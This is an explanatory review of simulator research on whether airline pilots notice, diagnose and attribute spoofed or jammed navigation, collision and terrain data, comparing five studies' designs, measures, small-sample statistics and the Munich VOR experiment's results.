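# Pilot preparedness for cyber-attacks on aircraft systems: how it is tested and what the experiments show

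## What does a cyber-attack look like from the pilot's seat, and why is it harder than a fault?

A cyber-attack on an aircraft is a deliberate attempt to disrupt, alter or falsify the data that its systems use. Much of an airliner's data comes from outside, including positions from satellites, bearings from radio beacons on the ground, text messages from controllers and replies from other aircraft's transponders. An attacker can jam these signals with noise so that the receiver loses them, or spoof them by sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real. Most security work aims to keep attackers out. Researchers who study pilot preparedness assume that an attack has succeeded and ask whether the crew notices, what the crew thinks is wrong, and whether the aircraft still lands safely. They cannot test this with passengers aboard, so most of the evidence comes from flight simulator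 experiments, which differ considerably in design.

An airliner normally has two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, and the pilot monitoring checks the instruments and talks to the ground. Both follow standard procedures, and when something breaks they turn to a handbook of checklists for known faults. AIA and ALPA's *Joint Recommendations for Aviation Cybersecurity* (2022), which came out of talks between American manufacturers and an airline pilots' union, describes how engineers develop the alerts and checklists. They list the ways each function of the aircraft can fail, rank the failures by severity and by how quickly the crew must react, then choose a message and write a procedure for each. US rules sort the messages into three levels. Warnings need an immediate response, cautions need immediate attention and a later response, and advisories may need no response.

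Every alert is therefore for a failure that somebody foresaw. Most alerts also show only whether a system is working, so aircraft seldom flag a working system that is receiving bad data. According to AIA and ALPA, one of the biggest concerns for pilots is knowing when they can no longer trust an instrument, because their training and procedures rely on the indications being correct.

### The systems and their cross-checks

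Experimenters in this field falsify one or more of seven systems.

| System | What it gives the crew | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| VOR | A needle shows the direction to or from a radio beacon on the ground. | Other beacons, a distance readout or a view of the ground may disagree with the needle. |
| ILS | Radio beams lead the aircraft to the runway, one for left and right and one, the glideslope, for height. | Pilots can work out their descent angle from forward and vertical speed, or compare height with distance to the runway. |
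| TCAS | It warns of nearby traffic and can order a climb or descent, known as a resolution advisory. | The view outside and the controller's radar may show no such aircraft. |
| GPWS | It warns that the ground is too close; the newer EGPWS adds satellite position and a terrain map. | The pressure altimeter may put the aircraft well above the safe altitude printed on the chart. |
| GNSS | Satellites, including the American GPS, supply position and time. | Inertial units, which sense the aircraft's own motion, and ground beacons give a separate position. |
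| FMS | This computer holds the route, works out the position and guides the autopilot. | Direct beacon readings can expose a wrong position, and the controller's clearance a wrong route. |
| ACARS | This text link carries clearances, weather reports and maintenance data. | The crew can ask the sender by voice radio. |

Some of these checks are strong. AIA and ALPA point out that TCAS has to interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and get a reply before it can issue a resolution advisory. An impostor on voice radio risks being caught because pilots know many of their controllers by voice and read every instruction back, and other crews are listening on the frequency.

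Other checks are weaker than they look because the systems share data sources. The FMS and the EGPWS terrain map both use the satellite position, and so does ADS-B, the broadcast by which aircraft report where they are to controllers and to each other. If that position is false, several displays can agree and all be wrong. AIA and ALPA cite a standard for data communications under which a hazard arises only when two out of three functions (navigation, surveillance, communications) are wrong or missing, and they judge a coordinated attack on two of them very unlikely. That reasoning is sound for independent systems, but a single false satellite position could affect both navigation and surveillance. Cross-checks also take time, and a resolution advisory leaves the crew only seconds to respond.

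### Accident and intent

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) takes its definitions of safety and security from Donald Firesmith. Safety is the degree to which people prevent, detect and properly react to accidental harm, and security is the same for malicious harm. For a long time, aviation rules dealt almost entirely with safety. The American design rule requires any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, but AIA and ALPA note that it did not address deliberate acts. European regulators added a rule on intentional electronic interference in 2020.

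Two unrelated parts rarely fail by accident in the same minute, but that improbability gives much less protection against an attacker, who can choose the parts and the time. The pilot sees only a reading, not how likely it was or whether someone intended it, and might do three things with it: notice that something is wrong, diagnose which system is wrong, and attribute the problem to a deliberate act. A pilot can notice that two positions disagree without knowing which to believe, or correctly discard the satellite position but blame a faulty receiver rather than an attack.

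A crew may not need the third level, attribution. Under one industry security standard, which AIA and ALPA quote, the aircraft should alert the crew to the effect on safety and to the resources that remain, but need not identify the cause. There is a good case for leaving the cause out, because a crew with a false position must navigate by other means whether a fault or an attacker made it false. Gontar and colleagues nonetheless think that pilots experience the two situations differently. The difference is most likely to show in what the crew expects next. A failed receiver gives the crew little reason to doubt the other instruments, whereas a person who has falsified one signal may falsify another. So diagnosis may be enough for the next turn or descent, while attribution matters more for deciding which instruments to trust for the rest of the flight.

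### A hydraulic leak and a swinging needle

Gontar and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two cases. In the first, a hydraulic system starts to leak. An alert identifies the system and reports low pressure. A second alert, for low fluid level, may follow, and the crew expects it. The pilot monitoring finds the checklist. On some aircraft types, a display also lists what the aircraft has lost. The pilots now know what has failed and most of what will follow. For instance, they know that the flaps and slats (the surfaces that give extra lift at low speed) will move more slowly, and they can allow for that before they need them.

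In the second case the aircraft is flying towards a VOR beacon. The needle normally swings 180 degrees when an aircraft passes over the beacon, so pilots take the swing as a sign that they have just flown overhead. Suppose it swings while the beacon is still several miles ahead. No alert sounds, because a healthy instrument shows the same swing above a beacon. To the pilots, the swing could mean that they have reached the beacon earlier than they expected, that they tuned the wrong station, that the receiver or the beacon is faulty, or that someone is falsifying the signal. These explanations call for different actions, and the pilots have no checklist for choosing among them. A distance readout that still shows miles to run would be strong evidence that they have not reached the beacon, provided that a pilot looks at it and still believes it.

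The crew also cannot tell what will happen next. Gontar and colleagues add that pilots who follow their procedures automatically are predictable, so an attacker who knows the procedures could use them to direct the crew's actions.

The two cases are near opposite ends of a range. Some accidental faults are very confusing, and some attacks are obvious. Jamming, for example, can make the satellite position disappear, and the crew knows that it is gone. The claim that an attack is harder than a fault is most convincing for spoofing, in which the instrument keeps working but shows false information.

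### Clear cues, and options for acting on them

Simulator researchers have borrowed two models to describe this difficulty. The first is the cue-clarity model, which NASA researcher Judith Orasanu and her colleagues set out in 1993. It sorts situations by how clear the cue is and how many responses are prescribed. In Gontar and colleagues' examples, an alert for low pressure in a particular hydraulic system is clear, while a message to expect weather changes en route is ambiguous. Pilots may have one prescribed response, several to choose from, or none, in which case they must invent one. Workload is heaviest when no response is prescribed, and an ambiguous cue adds to it. The swinging needle is ambiguous and has no prescribed response.

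Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, develop the second property into three types of decision: rule-based, choice and creative. They expect creative decisions to be the hardest, because crews get the least help from their surroundings. They also distinguish between misreading the situation, and so solving the wrong problem, and reading it correctly but choosing the wrong action. A pilot who turns at the false swing because the beacon seems to be behind the aircraft has made the first kind of error, because the turn would be right if the beacon really were behind.

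Ambiguous evidence also makes crews more likely to stick with the plan they are already following. US accident investigators examined 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause, and found tactical decision errors in 25 of them. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, report that about three-quarters of those errors were decisions to continue with the original plan despite signs that conditions had changed. Orasanu and Martin suggest one reason is that a diversion or a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) has drawbacks, which pilots find harder to justify on unclear evidence. None of these accidents was an attack, and because the sample includes only accidents, it cannot show how often crews continue in the same way and land safely. But the findings make it plausible that an odd reading alone will often fail to change a crew's mind.

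The model doesn't account for deception, because it grades cues by how clear they are, and a false cue can be clear. A spurious resolution advisory or ground warning is unmistakable and has a single prescribed response, so it would count as an easy case under the model, yet the crew gets into trouble by obeying it promptly. For attacks, whether the cue is valid has to be a separate question. Gontar and colleagues come close to this when they note, following the psychologist Gary Klein, that people build expertise only where the cues they learn from are valid.

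### How people come to suspect deception

The second model deals with validity directly. Stefano Grazioli developed it for people shopping on the internet, and Gontar and colleagues carry it over to the cockpit. It has four steps:

1. Activation. People continually compare what they see with what they expect, and a mismatch catches their attention. A pilot on approach knows roughly which rate of descent belongs to the present speed, and another figure stands out.
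2. Hypothesis generation. They think of explanations for the mismatch.
3. Hypothesis evaluation. They test each explanation against some standard from their own field, such as what a failed beacon normally looks like, and accept or reject it.
4. Global assessment. They combine the explanations that survive into one verdict on whether the information is deceptive.

Activation corresponds to noticing. Diagnosing and attributing both depend on the later steps, and a pilot who doesn't consider an explanation at the second step cannot reach it at the fourth. In the needle example, a pilot who considers only an early overflight, a tuning mistake and a broken receiver will test those three and settle on the best of them, even if it fits badly. Further oddities do not help, because the pilot can blame them on the same receiver or a second fault. In probability terms, an explanation that starts at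 zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The pilot may still fly safely by dropping the VOR and navigating by something else, but cannot confirm an attack.

Gontar and colleagues therefore call generating this hypothesis the key element, though Grazioli's own results suggest it matters less. Grazioli (2004), in *Where did they go wrong?*, sent eighty business students either to a real commercial website or to a copy with six deceptive changes. Prompting students to consider deception helped only weakly. Skill at evaluating that idea distinguished successful students from unsuccessful ones much more sharply. According to *Phishing and Pharming and Phraud, oh my*, a newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International, students were about as likely to suspect the real site (32%) as the deceptive copy (30%).

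Professional experience doesn't reliably help people detect deception either. In *Detecting Deception* (Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues, 2001), 24 partners in international accounting firms reviewed four cases of real companies that had committed financial fraud, without being told about the fraud. Many missed the manipulations, and a small number caught them consistently. *Detecting Deception* attributes the successes to a habit of considering what management might want to achieve through each inconsistency, and the failures to flaws in the accounting knowledge needed to apply that habit. Auditors seldom encounter fraud and pilots seldom encounter attacks, so the comparison is fair up to a point, but pilots must also keep flying the aircraft while they investigate. A pilot using the same approach would ask what someone would have to falsify to make the crew turn at a given point, and would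 need to know a good deal about the systems to answer. Telling pilots that attacks exist would give them the hypothesis, but they would still have to learn most of what they need to evaluate it.

Both models are incomplete. If the falsified data match what the pilot expects, there is no mismatch to notice and the first step never happens. The deception model also stops at the pilot's judgment, so it does not predict what the pilot will do next.

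### Trust and false alarms

Whether a pilot looks for a mismatch depends partly on trust. Gontar and colleagues review experiments in several fields showing that people trust an automated system more when it is reliable and less after it errs, and that they may stop using a system they distrust. This serves pilots well in normal flying, but during an attack a pilot may follow a false reading because that instrument has always been right or, once deceived, may disregard a different instrument that is correct. Researchers disagree on how far distrust of one function spreads to others.

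A cockpit warning could alert pilots to a cyber-attack, but it could also miss an attack or give a false alarm. People who have heard several false alarms respond late to a true one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, and high workload makes it worse. Pilots already encounter unreliable alerts. In a 2003 analysis that Gontar and colleagues cite, false alarms and misses made up about 40% of the alarm-related events in an American database of aviation safety reports.

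Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can give far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one flight in 100,000 is attacked, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one clean flight in 1,000. Over 100,000 flights, it will give about one true alarm and about 100 false ones. A pilot who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* makes the general point that evaluations overstate a detector's accuracy if they ignore how rare deception is. On routes where satellite interference is common, a much larger share of alarms would be true, and a warning may well be useful.

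### How the question reached the pilots

*Surveying Aviation Professionals on the Security of the Air Traffic Control System* (Strohmeier, Niedbala and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 242 people in 24 countries, including 79 private pilots, 64 commercial pilots and 43 air traffic controllers. The respondents rated 15 wireless technologies and thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would feed false information into most of them. Voice radio was the clear exception, probably because many respondents had heard intruders on it. They considered the VOR among the systems least likely to be attacked. They expected false information to have the most serious safety consequences in ILS, TCAS and voice radio.

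Strohmeier and colleagues regard all 15 technologies as inherently insecure because nobody designed them with security in mind, and they conclude that knowledge of the problem is limited and uneven. After allowing for familiarity with the technology, controllers were 40% more likely than pilots to give a higher rating for the effect on safety. The researchers speculate that the two groups differ over how much depends on the technology and how much on the pilot. One respondent took the reassuring view that "all the systems today are human mediated."

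The survey measured opinions, and its respondents were partly self-selected. Six of the eight aviation forums that the team approached would not post the questionnaire, two of them because they feared bad publicity. The survey is decent evidence that many professionals in 2015 did not expect an attack through their instruments, but it doesn't show how they would have handled one.

The German pilots' union Vereinigung Cockpit called pilots the last line of defence in 2017, and Gontar and colleagues adopt the phrase in arguing for training and procedures. Miller and Holley (2022), in *Assessing Human Factors and Cyber Attacks at the Human-Machine Interface*, go further and argue that an attack could become catastrophic only if the human operator also failed. Their main example, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, fits this argument poorly. No attacker was involved. A faulty sensor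 led an automated system to push the nose down, and a mass of alarms overwhelmed the pilots. American investigators criticised Boeing for failing to assess the problem properly during certification, and Miller and Holley themselves add weak training to the causes. Attributing such an outcome to human error assumes that the crew had a reasonable chance of preventing it.

AIA and ALPA object to relying on that chance. They argue that if aircraft cannot detect attacks and notify the crew, pilots become the means of detection by default, though their expertise varies and they have no structure to work in. The industry no longer accepts improvised troubleshooting of mechanical failures, and they see no reason to accept it for cyber-attacks. The pilots among them want the aircraft to detect such events in flight and report those that could affect safety. They concede that nobody has yet settled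 how to identify an event correctly, where to set the threshold for an alert, or what the crew should do when an alert appears.

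## How do researchers test pilots against an attack in a simulator?

Five simulator studies provide most of the direct evidence on how pilots handle falsified data. Gontar and colleagues, from Munich and Toulouse, tested pilots with a beacon needle that swung too early. The German Aerospace Center ran trials for EASA, the European aviation regulator, reported in papers including *What the Hack Happened to the Flight Deck* (Buch, Geister and colleagues, 2019). In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues gave airline pilots false collision, terrain and landing guidance. French and Israeli authorities worked with the airline ASL on *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on whether crews need cybersecurity training. The most recent study, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses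 Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), tested student pilots in a simulated light aircraft.

Boeing applied for a patent on this kind of test in December 2014 and received it three years later. In *System and method for evaluating cyber-attacks on aircraft*, Nguyen, Shelton and Mitchell (2017) describe a simulator that attacks one or more aircraft systems while sensors record the pilot's response, including where the pilot looks and for how long. They argue that computer security offers some protection, but that nobody had a way to simulate an attack's effect on the pilot. Their patent claims also cover using the recordings to develop defences and a pilot training module. The five research teams followed much the same plan but made different compromises, so their percentages are seldom directly comparable.

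| Study | False data | Pilots | Simulator | What pilots knew | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gontar and colleagues, Munich-Toulouse, 2018 | VOR | 22 pilots, one per flight | Fixed cockpit with the flight model of a Dornier 728 | Cover story about cockpit design | Attack or none, between pilots; warning or none, within each pilot |
| Buch and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2019 | Load data, route, FMS and its database, satellite position | Seven flights, mostly one airline pilot with an actor as co-pilot | Full A320 cockpit on a moving platform | Cover story | No control group; some attacks on only some flights |
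| Smith and colleagues, Oxford-Armasuisse, 2020 | TCAS, GPWS, glideslope | 30 A320 pilots, one per flight | Desktop computers with an A330 model | The topic, but not the type or timing of the attacks | Three attacks on every pilot, in a fixed order |
| Eymoz and colleagues, French-Israeli, 2023 | Altitude seen by the controller, load data, fuel, GPS, EGPWS | 16 pilots in eight crews | Boeing 737-800 training simulator | Cover story about a rudder programme | Crews with or without a cybersecurity course |
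| Durieux and colleagues, Embry-Riddle, 2025 | GPS distance, heading and speed | 30 student pilots, one per flight | Cessna 172 | The flight plans, after a questionnaire on GPS | Three levels of experience |

### Choosing the attack

Eymoz and colleagues chose their five attacks by four criteria. The crew had to be able to detect the attack, because a completely hidden one would reveal nothing about how pilots respond. The crew's actions had to make a difference. The effects had to differ from those of a standard fault, for which the crew would run an existing checklist. The attack also had to be credible, which excluded spectacular events such as an engine shutting down or an intruder taking over the flight controls. The team did not try to prove that any of the attacks would work on a real 737.

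These criteria can conflict. The team made the fuel gauges read too high because a falling reading could come from a leak, for which crews have a checklist. That choice satisfied the third criterion but made the attack fit the fourth less well, and the team concedes that this was probably the least likely of its five attacks. The GPS attack was credible, but it ended in a navigation alert for which the standard response is to break off the approach, so it resembled a fault more than it should under the third criterion.

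The first two criteria also limit how far the results generalize. A team that leaves out undetectable attacks cannot use its detection rate as an estimate for attacks in general, because it has removed the attacks every crew would miss. Leaving them out is a sensible way to study pilots, but it makes pilots look like a more effective safeguard than they would be across all possible attacks.

The German researchers ranked possible attacks by likelihood and effect on safety, much as engineers do when they certify a large aircraft, and chose several of the highest-ranked ones. Gontar and colleagues wanted an attack that about half the pilots would fail to handle, because if all the pilots succeeded or all failed, the researchers couldn't learn what makes the difference. Their failure rate therefore depends partly on how hard they made the task, so it is not an estimate of how often airline pilots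 would fail.

Smith and colleagues chose attacks meant to disrupt a flight rather than destroy the aircraft, because they thought it unfair to judge how quickly pilots avoid a crash with unfamiliar controls. Their results therefore cannot support strong conclusions about the most dangerous attacks, in which a few seconds could decide the outcome.

### Who flies, and with whom

Pilots in the Munich experiment had to have passed the theory examination for an airline or multi-crew licence, and to have more than 50 hours of instrument flying and more than 32 hours in a turbine aircraft. Their total experience ranged from 140 to 23,000 flight hours. Gontar and colleagues randomly assigned them to an attack group or a no-attack group, but there were too few pilots for this to balance experience between the groups. The attack group averaged about 6,060 hours and the other group about 950, so a difference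 between their results could come from the attack, experience or both. Experience is less of a problem when comparing flights with and without a warning, because the same pilots flew both.

Smith and colleagues avoided some of this variation by accepting only pilots who held an A320 qualification or had recently moved to a larger Airbus. These pilots had similar training but different amounts of experience. The captains had flown commercially for a median of 19 years and the first officers for 4.5. The team recruited them through pilot forums for a study of aviation cybersecurity, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average airline pilot. Durieux and colleagues instead studied the effect of experience, with 7 beginners, 14 intermediate students and 9 who held a commercial licence or an instructor rating. Even the most experienced group were students, so the study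 provides little evidence about airline captains.

Testing pilots in crews of two is realistic, since the pilot monitoring is there to catch what the pilot flying misses. But it requires more volunteers, because the two members of a crew influence each other and so count as one observation. The 16 pilots in the French-Israeli experiment therefore provide eight observations. Testing pilots individually gives twice as many observations for the same number of volunteers but loses the cross-checking. In the Oxford study, the experimenter pressed buttons when the pilot asked and acted as the controller, but gave no help with decisions.

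As a compromise, the German team had an airline pilot sit as captain and pilot monitoring while a member of the simulator staff acted as the co-pilot, who flew the aircraft and behaved as similarly as possible on every flight. The team invited two airline pilots for one flight to check that the actor behaved like a real colleague, and was satisfied, though one flight is limited evidence. An actor who knows about the attack also cannot discover it first or argue over what it means. The design is therefore good for testing whether a captain checks the data, but much weaker for testing how a crew works out together what has gone wrong.

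### What the simulator leaves true

The German Aerospace Center had the most elaborate equipment, a complete A320 cockpit on a moving platform. *IACT Project*, another paper on the trials, explains that researchers adapted it to study false satellite positions. Gontar and colleagues avoided the A320's handling so that pilots who knew it would have no advantage. They also disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle to increase the pilots' workload by making them fly by hand. That makes the experiment more sensitive but less like an ordinary airline flight, in which the autopilot would leave the pilot more time to think.

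A convincing cockpit is of limited use if the false data are incomplete. In the Embry-Riddle study, the software could falsify the main flight display but not the map beside it, so a student who compared the two could see the aircraft's true position throughout the flight. Durieux and colleagues accept that this influenced decisions and limited the number of errors. The Oxford simulator had similar gaps: its terrain alarm sounded while the display of height above the ground showed nothing unusual, and the false aircraft on the collision display moved in ways that might have revealed they were false.

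Simulators can also leave out help that a real crew would have. Durieux and colleagues excluded controllers, alarms and backup navigation to isolate the pilot's own judgment, although a controller might well notice an aircraft leaving its route. Leaving out the controller made the students' task harder, and nobody knows how far this offset the help they got from the true map. EASA's *CYBER*, a newer project whose members include the German Aerospace Center and Airbus Protect, plans to simulate as much of the infrastructure as possible, on the ground as well as aboard.

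Researchers also choose the weather in the simulator. For the German trials, they set the cloud base at 300 feet and allowed the crew to descend to 250 feet before it had to see the runway. Pilots who came out of the cloud had almost no time to notice a false approach path by looking outside. A higher cloud base would have made the attack much easier to detect.

Simulators don't reproduce the danger of a real flight. Some of the students at Embry-Riddle did things that would have been seriously hazardous in a real Cessna, and Durieux and colleagues suspect that the low stakes also kept the workload ratings down. Pilots in the German trials said they would have looked further into a large change in their load data on a real flight. But pilots may also be more watchful in a simulator than on a routine flight, because they know that things go wrong there.

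Smith and colleagues asked their 30 pilots whether the simulator set-up had limited them. Eight felt heavily limited and 18 somewhat limited, mostly because they had no second pilot and the controls were not those of an Airbus. Yet for each of the three attacks, at least 27 said they would act the same way in a real aircraft. That is mildly reassuring, but the pilots were predicting their own behaviour, and they gave their answers face to face with the person who had designed the test.

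### Cover stories and surprise

Three of the five teams hid the purpose of the experiment. The French-Israeli team had the most thorough cover story. It gave every crew a computer-based course on an improvement programme for the 737's rudder, then introduced a matching fictional rudder problem six minutes into the flight. The trained group also took a course on cyber threats just before the flight, which could have revealed the experiment's purpose. Any such hint would have favoured the trained crews, so this possibility strengthens the finding that the cyber course made no clear difference.

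Smith and colleagues told volunteers the topic because they had no pilots of their own to call on, and most of those who came had to fit a long journey around a flying schedule. The pilots did not know which systems the team would attack, or when. The researchers expect that knowing the topic, if it had any effect, made the pilots more alert, so the study gives a "best case" reaction. This is convincing for whether pilots notice a problem, but knowing the topic seriously limits what the study can show about whether they would attribute the problem to an attack, because the volunteers already had an explanation that an unsuspecting pilot would have to think of. Pilots who expect tampering may also be quicker to switch off a warning system, which is not obviously a best-case reaction.

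It isn't clear how much the Embry-Riddle students knew beforehand. Before flying, they rated their trust in GPS and their understanding of its risks. Durieux and colleagues needed these ratings for their analysis, but the questions may have made the students more sceptical of GPS during the flight. Asking them afterwards would have avoided this, but the flight would then have influenced the answers.

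A cover story can keep an attack unexpected only the first time. Gontar and colleagues gave each pilot five flights, of which two counted toward the results and three were ordinary flights that made the pattern harder to guess. Even so, pilots in the attack group met the same false swing twice, and the second cannot have been as surprising as the first. In the Oxford study, the experimenter explained the attacks during the interviews, and every pilot met them in the same order, so what pilots had already learned may partly explain why they handled one attack better than another. Varying the order would have spread that effect across the three attacks.

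The French-Israeli team placed all five attacks in a single flight of a little over 70 minutes. The team expected that a crew that had seen its GPS position drift might link the false terrain alarm that followed to the same cause. A real attacker could well combine attacks this way, so the sequence is realistic, but the five attacks are not independent tests of each crew.

Some of the Oxford pilots warned that simulated attacks could be "negative training", teaching pilots to ignore or distrust systems that are nearly always right. The concern is reasonable, because a pilot who has just sat through a series of false collision alerts must still obey the next real one within seconds. Eymoz and colleagues see a related risk that trained crews will wrongly blame an attack for any puzzling problem that has no procedure. Smith and colleagues recommend that instructors compare each attack with familiar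 faults and speak honestly about how likely it is. That advice applies to experiments as much as to courses. None of the five teams tested whether its pilots became too distrustful afterwards.

### What the pilots are compared with

Only Gontar and colleagues had a group of pilots fly the same approach without an attack. Half the pilots experienced the false needle swing and half did not, and each flew once with a warning from the controller and once without. The four combinations are called a hit (attack and warning), a miss (attack but no warning), a false alarm (warning but no attack) and a correct rejection (neither), which serves as the baseline. These terms describe the warning rather than the pilot's performance, so a pilot can fail after a hit or succeed after a miss.

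Researchers need a baseline because pilots make navigation errors in normal flight too. If three in ten pilots turned at the wrong point during an attack, a researcher would need to know how many turn there without one. The French-Israeli team attacked both of its groups, so it could test the effect of the course but not the effect of the attacks. The Embry-Riddle comparison shows how students at different levels performed under attack, but not how they would have flown the same routes with good data.

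Smith and colleagues had no control group either, but they set out in detail what they expected pilots to do. They predicted that pilots would follow an average of three or four false resolution advisories from the collision system before turning it down or off. Researchers can compare their results with a prediction like this, which is useful because the field has no agreed standard of correct behaviour.

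### What the researchers measure

**Workload.** The NASA-TLX has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The full version weights them by importance. The raw version, which Gontar and colleagues used, is simply their mean:

workload = (sum of the six ratings) ÷ 6

Averaging ratings of 60, 20, 50, 40, 60 and 40 gives a workload score of 45 out of 100. Durieux and colleagues also took the mean but reworded the questions to fit GPS spoofing. Smith and colleagues asked a single question with three main answers, ranging from no increase in workload to a significant increase. Because of these differences, scores from the three studies can't be compared directly.

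In Munich, pilots rated their trust in the system by scoring 12 statements, seven positive and five negative, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The trust score is the mean, with 7 as the strongest trust, so a rating of 6 on a negative statement has to count as 2. Durieux and colleagues compared their own average with the Munich figures, but the comparison is unsound. They used a scale from 1 to 6 and treated the Munich scale as though it also ended at 6. Their students also gave their ratings before flying, whereas the Munich pilots gave theirs after each flight.

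**Gaze.** A head-mounted tracker recorded where the Munich pilots looked during the 25 seconds after the attack began, which the researchers thought long enough to decide whether there was one. They sorted the instruments into three sets: those for basic flying, such as speed and altitude; those for navigation; and those that show the state of the engines and other systems. The attention ratio is:

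ratio for one set = glance time on that set ÷ glance time on all three sets

Suppose a pilot spends 9 of the 25 seconds on the flying instruments, 8 on navigation, 3 on the systems and 5 on a paper chart. The chart belongs to no set, so the total is 20 seconds and the ratios are 45%, 40% and 15%. If another pilot spends 9 seconds on the flying instruments but 10 on the chart, the total falls to 15 seconds and the ratio for flying rises to 60%, though both pilots watched those instruments for the same time. The three ratios always add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. The ratios show how pilots divide their attention among the instruments, but not whether they understood what they saw.

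At Embry-Riddle, a researcher watched the students' eyes and timed their glances with a stopwatch, which is a much rougher method. The three sets contained different instruments. For example, the system management set included all the backup instruments that work without GPS.

Gontar and colleagues judged each flight by its path, counting it as successful if the pilot began the turn no earlier than the chart required, at 3.8 nautical miles from the beacon. They preferred this to expert ratings because their earlier research had found that raters do not always agree. The measure is objective, but it is based only on when the pilot turned, so a pilot who never noticed the false swing would pass, and one who turned early for an unrelated reason would fail. Smith and colleagues used simulator records more descriptively, for example by reporting the height at which a pilot began a go-around.

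At Embry-Riddle, researchers classed the outcomes as success, failure (the false data misled the student) or danger (the student lost control of the situation). One analyst also coded signs of cognitive bias, such as starting an engine-failure procedure when the engine was fine. Durieux and colleagues call these codes exploratory. Because there was no second analyst, we can't tell how much the codes depend on one person's judgment.

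Eymoz and colleagues used a grid that analysts had already applied to large numbers of aviation safety reports. It has four yes-or-no questions each on readiness, recognition and reaction, and the analyst can also answer that the evidence is insufficient.

- Readiness: was the crew fit to fly, trained, able to manage the workload and engaged?
- Recognition: did it detect the problem, identify it correctly, understand its origin and recall a procedure that applied?
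- Reaction: did it act in time, in a good order and with the right procedure, and did that solve the problem?

The recognition questions nearly match noticing, diagnosing and attributing, but an analyst can credit a crew with understanding the origin of a problem even if the crew never considers that somebody caused it. The published grid also gives one answer per attack for all eight crews together, so it doesn't show whether the crews differed.

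Researchers have to ask pilots what they think caused a problem, and the wording can influence their answers. Immediately after the flight, Eymoz and colleagues gave each pilot a questionnaire that did not mention cyber-attacks, so any pilot who brought one up did so unprompted. A longer interview followed later, and then a survey, which 12 of the 16 pilots answered. Smith and colleagues asked pilots after each attack how confident they were, how much they trusted the systems and whether the aircraft had become less safe. They acknowledge that pilots may have answered more positively because the experimenter was asking, especially about whether such sessions would make good training.

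### How much a small sample can show

Tests with few crews give imprecise estimates. If none of eight crews gets into danger, the exact 95% interval for the true rate of danger runs from zero to about 37%. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which the probability of seeing no case in eight, (1 − *p*)⁸, falls to 2.5%. If six of seven crews accept a false message, the same method gives an interval from about 42% to nearly 100%, so the result does not establish that most crews would accept one. Thirty pilots give a narrower interval, but it is still wide. A result of 15 out of 30 is compatible with any true rate from 31% to 69%.

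Comparing groups is even harder. If four crews have had a course and four have not, and all the trained crews succeed while all the others fail, chance alone would produce a split this complete, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time. If only three trained crews succeed and the untrained crews all fail, the figure rises to 14%, which is too high for most researchers to accept the result as evidence of a difference. An experiment of this size can therefore detect only a very large effect. Eymoz and colleagues recognised the problem in advance and describe their work as qualitative.

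Missing data add to the uncertainty. Gontar and colleagues started with 22 pilots, but after one exclusion and some technical failures they had data from 21 for flight paths, 20 for workload and trust, and 19 for gaze. The intervals also assume that the participants are a random sample of all pilots. Volunteers and the staff of one airline are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

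Small experiments are much better at showing that something can happen than at proving safety. If one experienced captain accepts a false load sheet, the existing checks do not always work, and a good interview may show why. Safety is the hardest thing to prove because aviation aims for very low accident rates. Even if 1,000 crews in a row came through an attack unharmed, the 95% confidence interval would still allow a true rate of harm as high as about one in 270.

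## What happens when a navigation beacon is falsified, and does a warning help?

Of the five simulator experiments, only the one by Gontar and colleagues can separate the effect of an attack from the effect of a warning about it. Its 22 pilots flew the same approach to Munich with and without a controller's warning, and half of them saw the false needle swing. The evidence that the attack misled pilots is much stronger than the evidence that a warning helps. Without a warning, six of the ten attacked pilots whose flights counted turned too early, while all 11 pilots who were not attacked turned correctly.

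### The approach and the false swing

The test began at 5,500 feet, five nautical miles from the Munich VOR. Pilots flew by hand throughout, first to that beacon and then towards a second one, MDF. After passing a point 16 miles from MDF, they descended to 5,000 feet, and at 3.8 miles from it they had to turn left onto the track to the runway. On the way to the turn, the controller asked them to confirm their speed and altitude, which prompted them to fly precisely. The simulation ended soon after the turn because the team did not need the landing.

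The turn comes before the beacon, so an aircraft on this approach never passes over MDF and the needle should not swing. In the attack group, it swung 180 degrees while MDF was still eight miles ahead. A pilot who believed the needle would think the aircraft had passed the turning point and would turn left at once. The correct response was to fly straight for another 4.2 miles, which takes 84 seconds at 180 knots. Gontar and colleagues describe no change to the distance readout, so it should still have shown eight miles. They considered the problem fairly easy because the aircraft flew normally and pilots could use other beacons or descend below the cloud to look outside.

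On the warned flights, the controller called when the aircraft was 11 miles from MDF, three miles before the swing. The controller said the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised your systems", then banned further radio calls for security reasons, so that pilots could not ask for more information.

Gontar and colleagues deliberately made the warning vague to make pilots uncertain. It was also slightly misleading, because the attack was on a ground beacon and a pilot who took the message literally would have checked the aircraft. The radio ban meant that the warned pilots lost the controller's help as well. A more accurate warning from a controller who could still answer questions might well have worked better.

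### Six early turns out of ten

The team excluded one pilot from the attack group, so the flight-path analysis included ten pilots who faced an attack and 11 who did not.

| Flight | Correct turns | Workload (0 to 100) | Gaze on flying instruments | Gaze on navigation instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning (correct rejection) | 11 of 11 | 24.1 | 60% | 27% |
| No attack, warning (false alarm) | 8 of 11 | 37.0 | 39% | 23% |
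| Attack, warning (hit) | 7 of 10 | 41.7 | about 40% | 39% |
| Attack, no warning (miss) | 4 of 10 | 48.9 | 35% | 47% |

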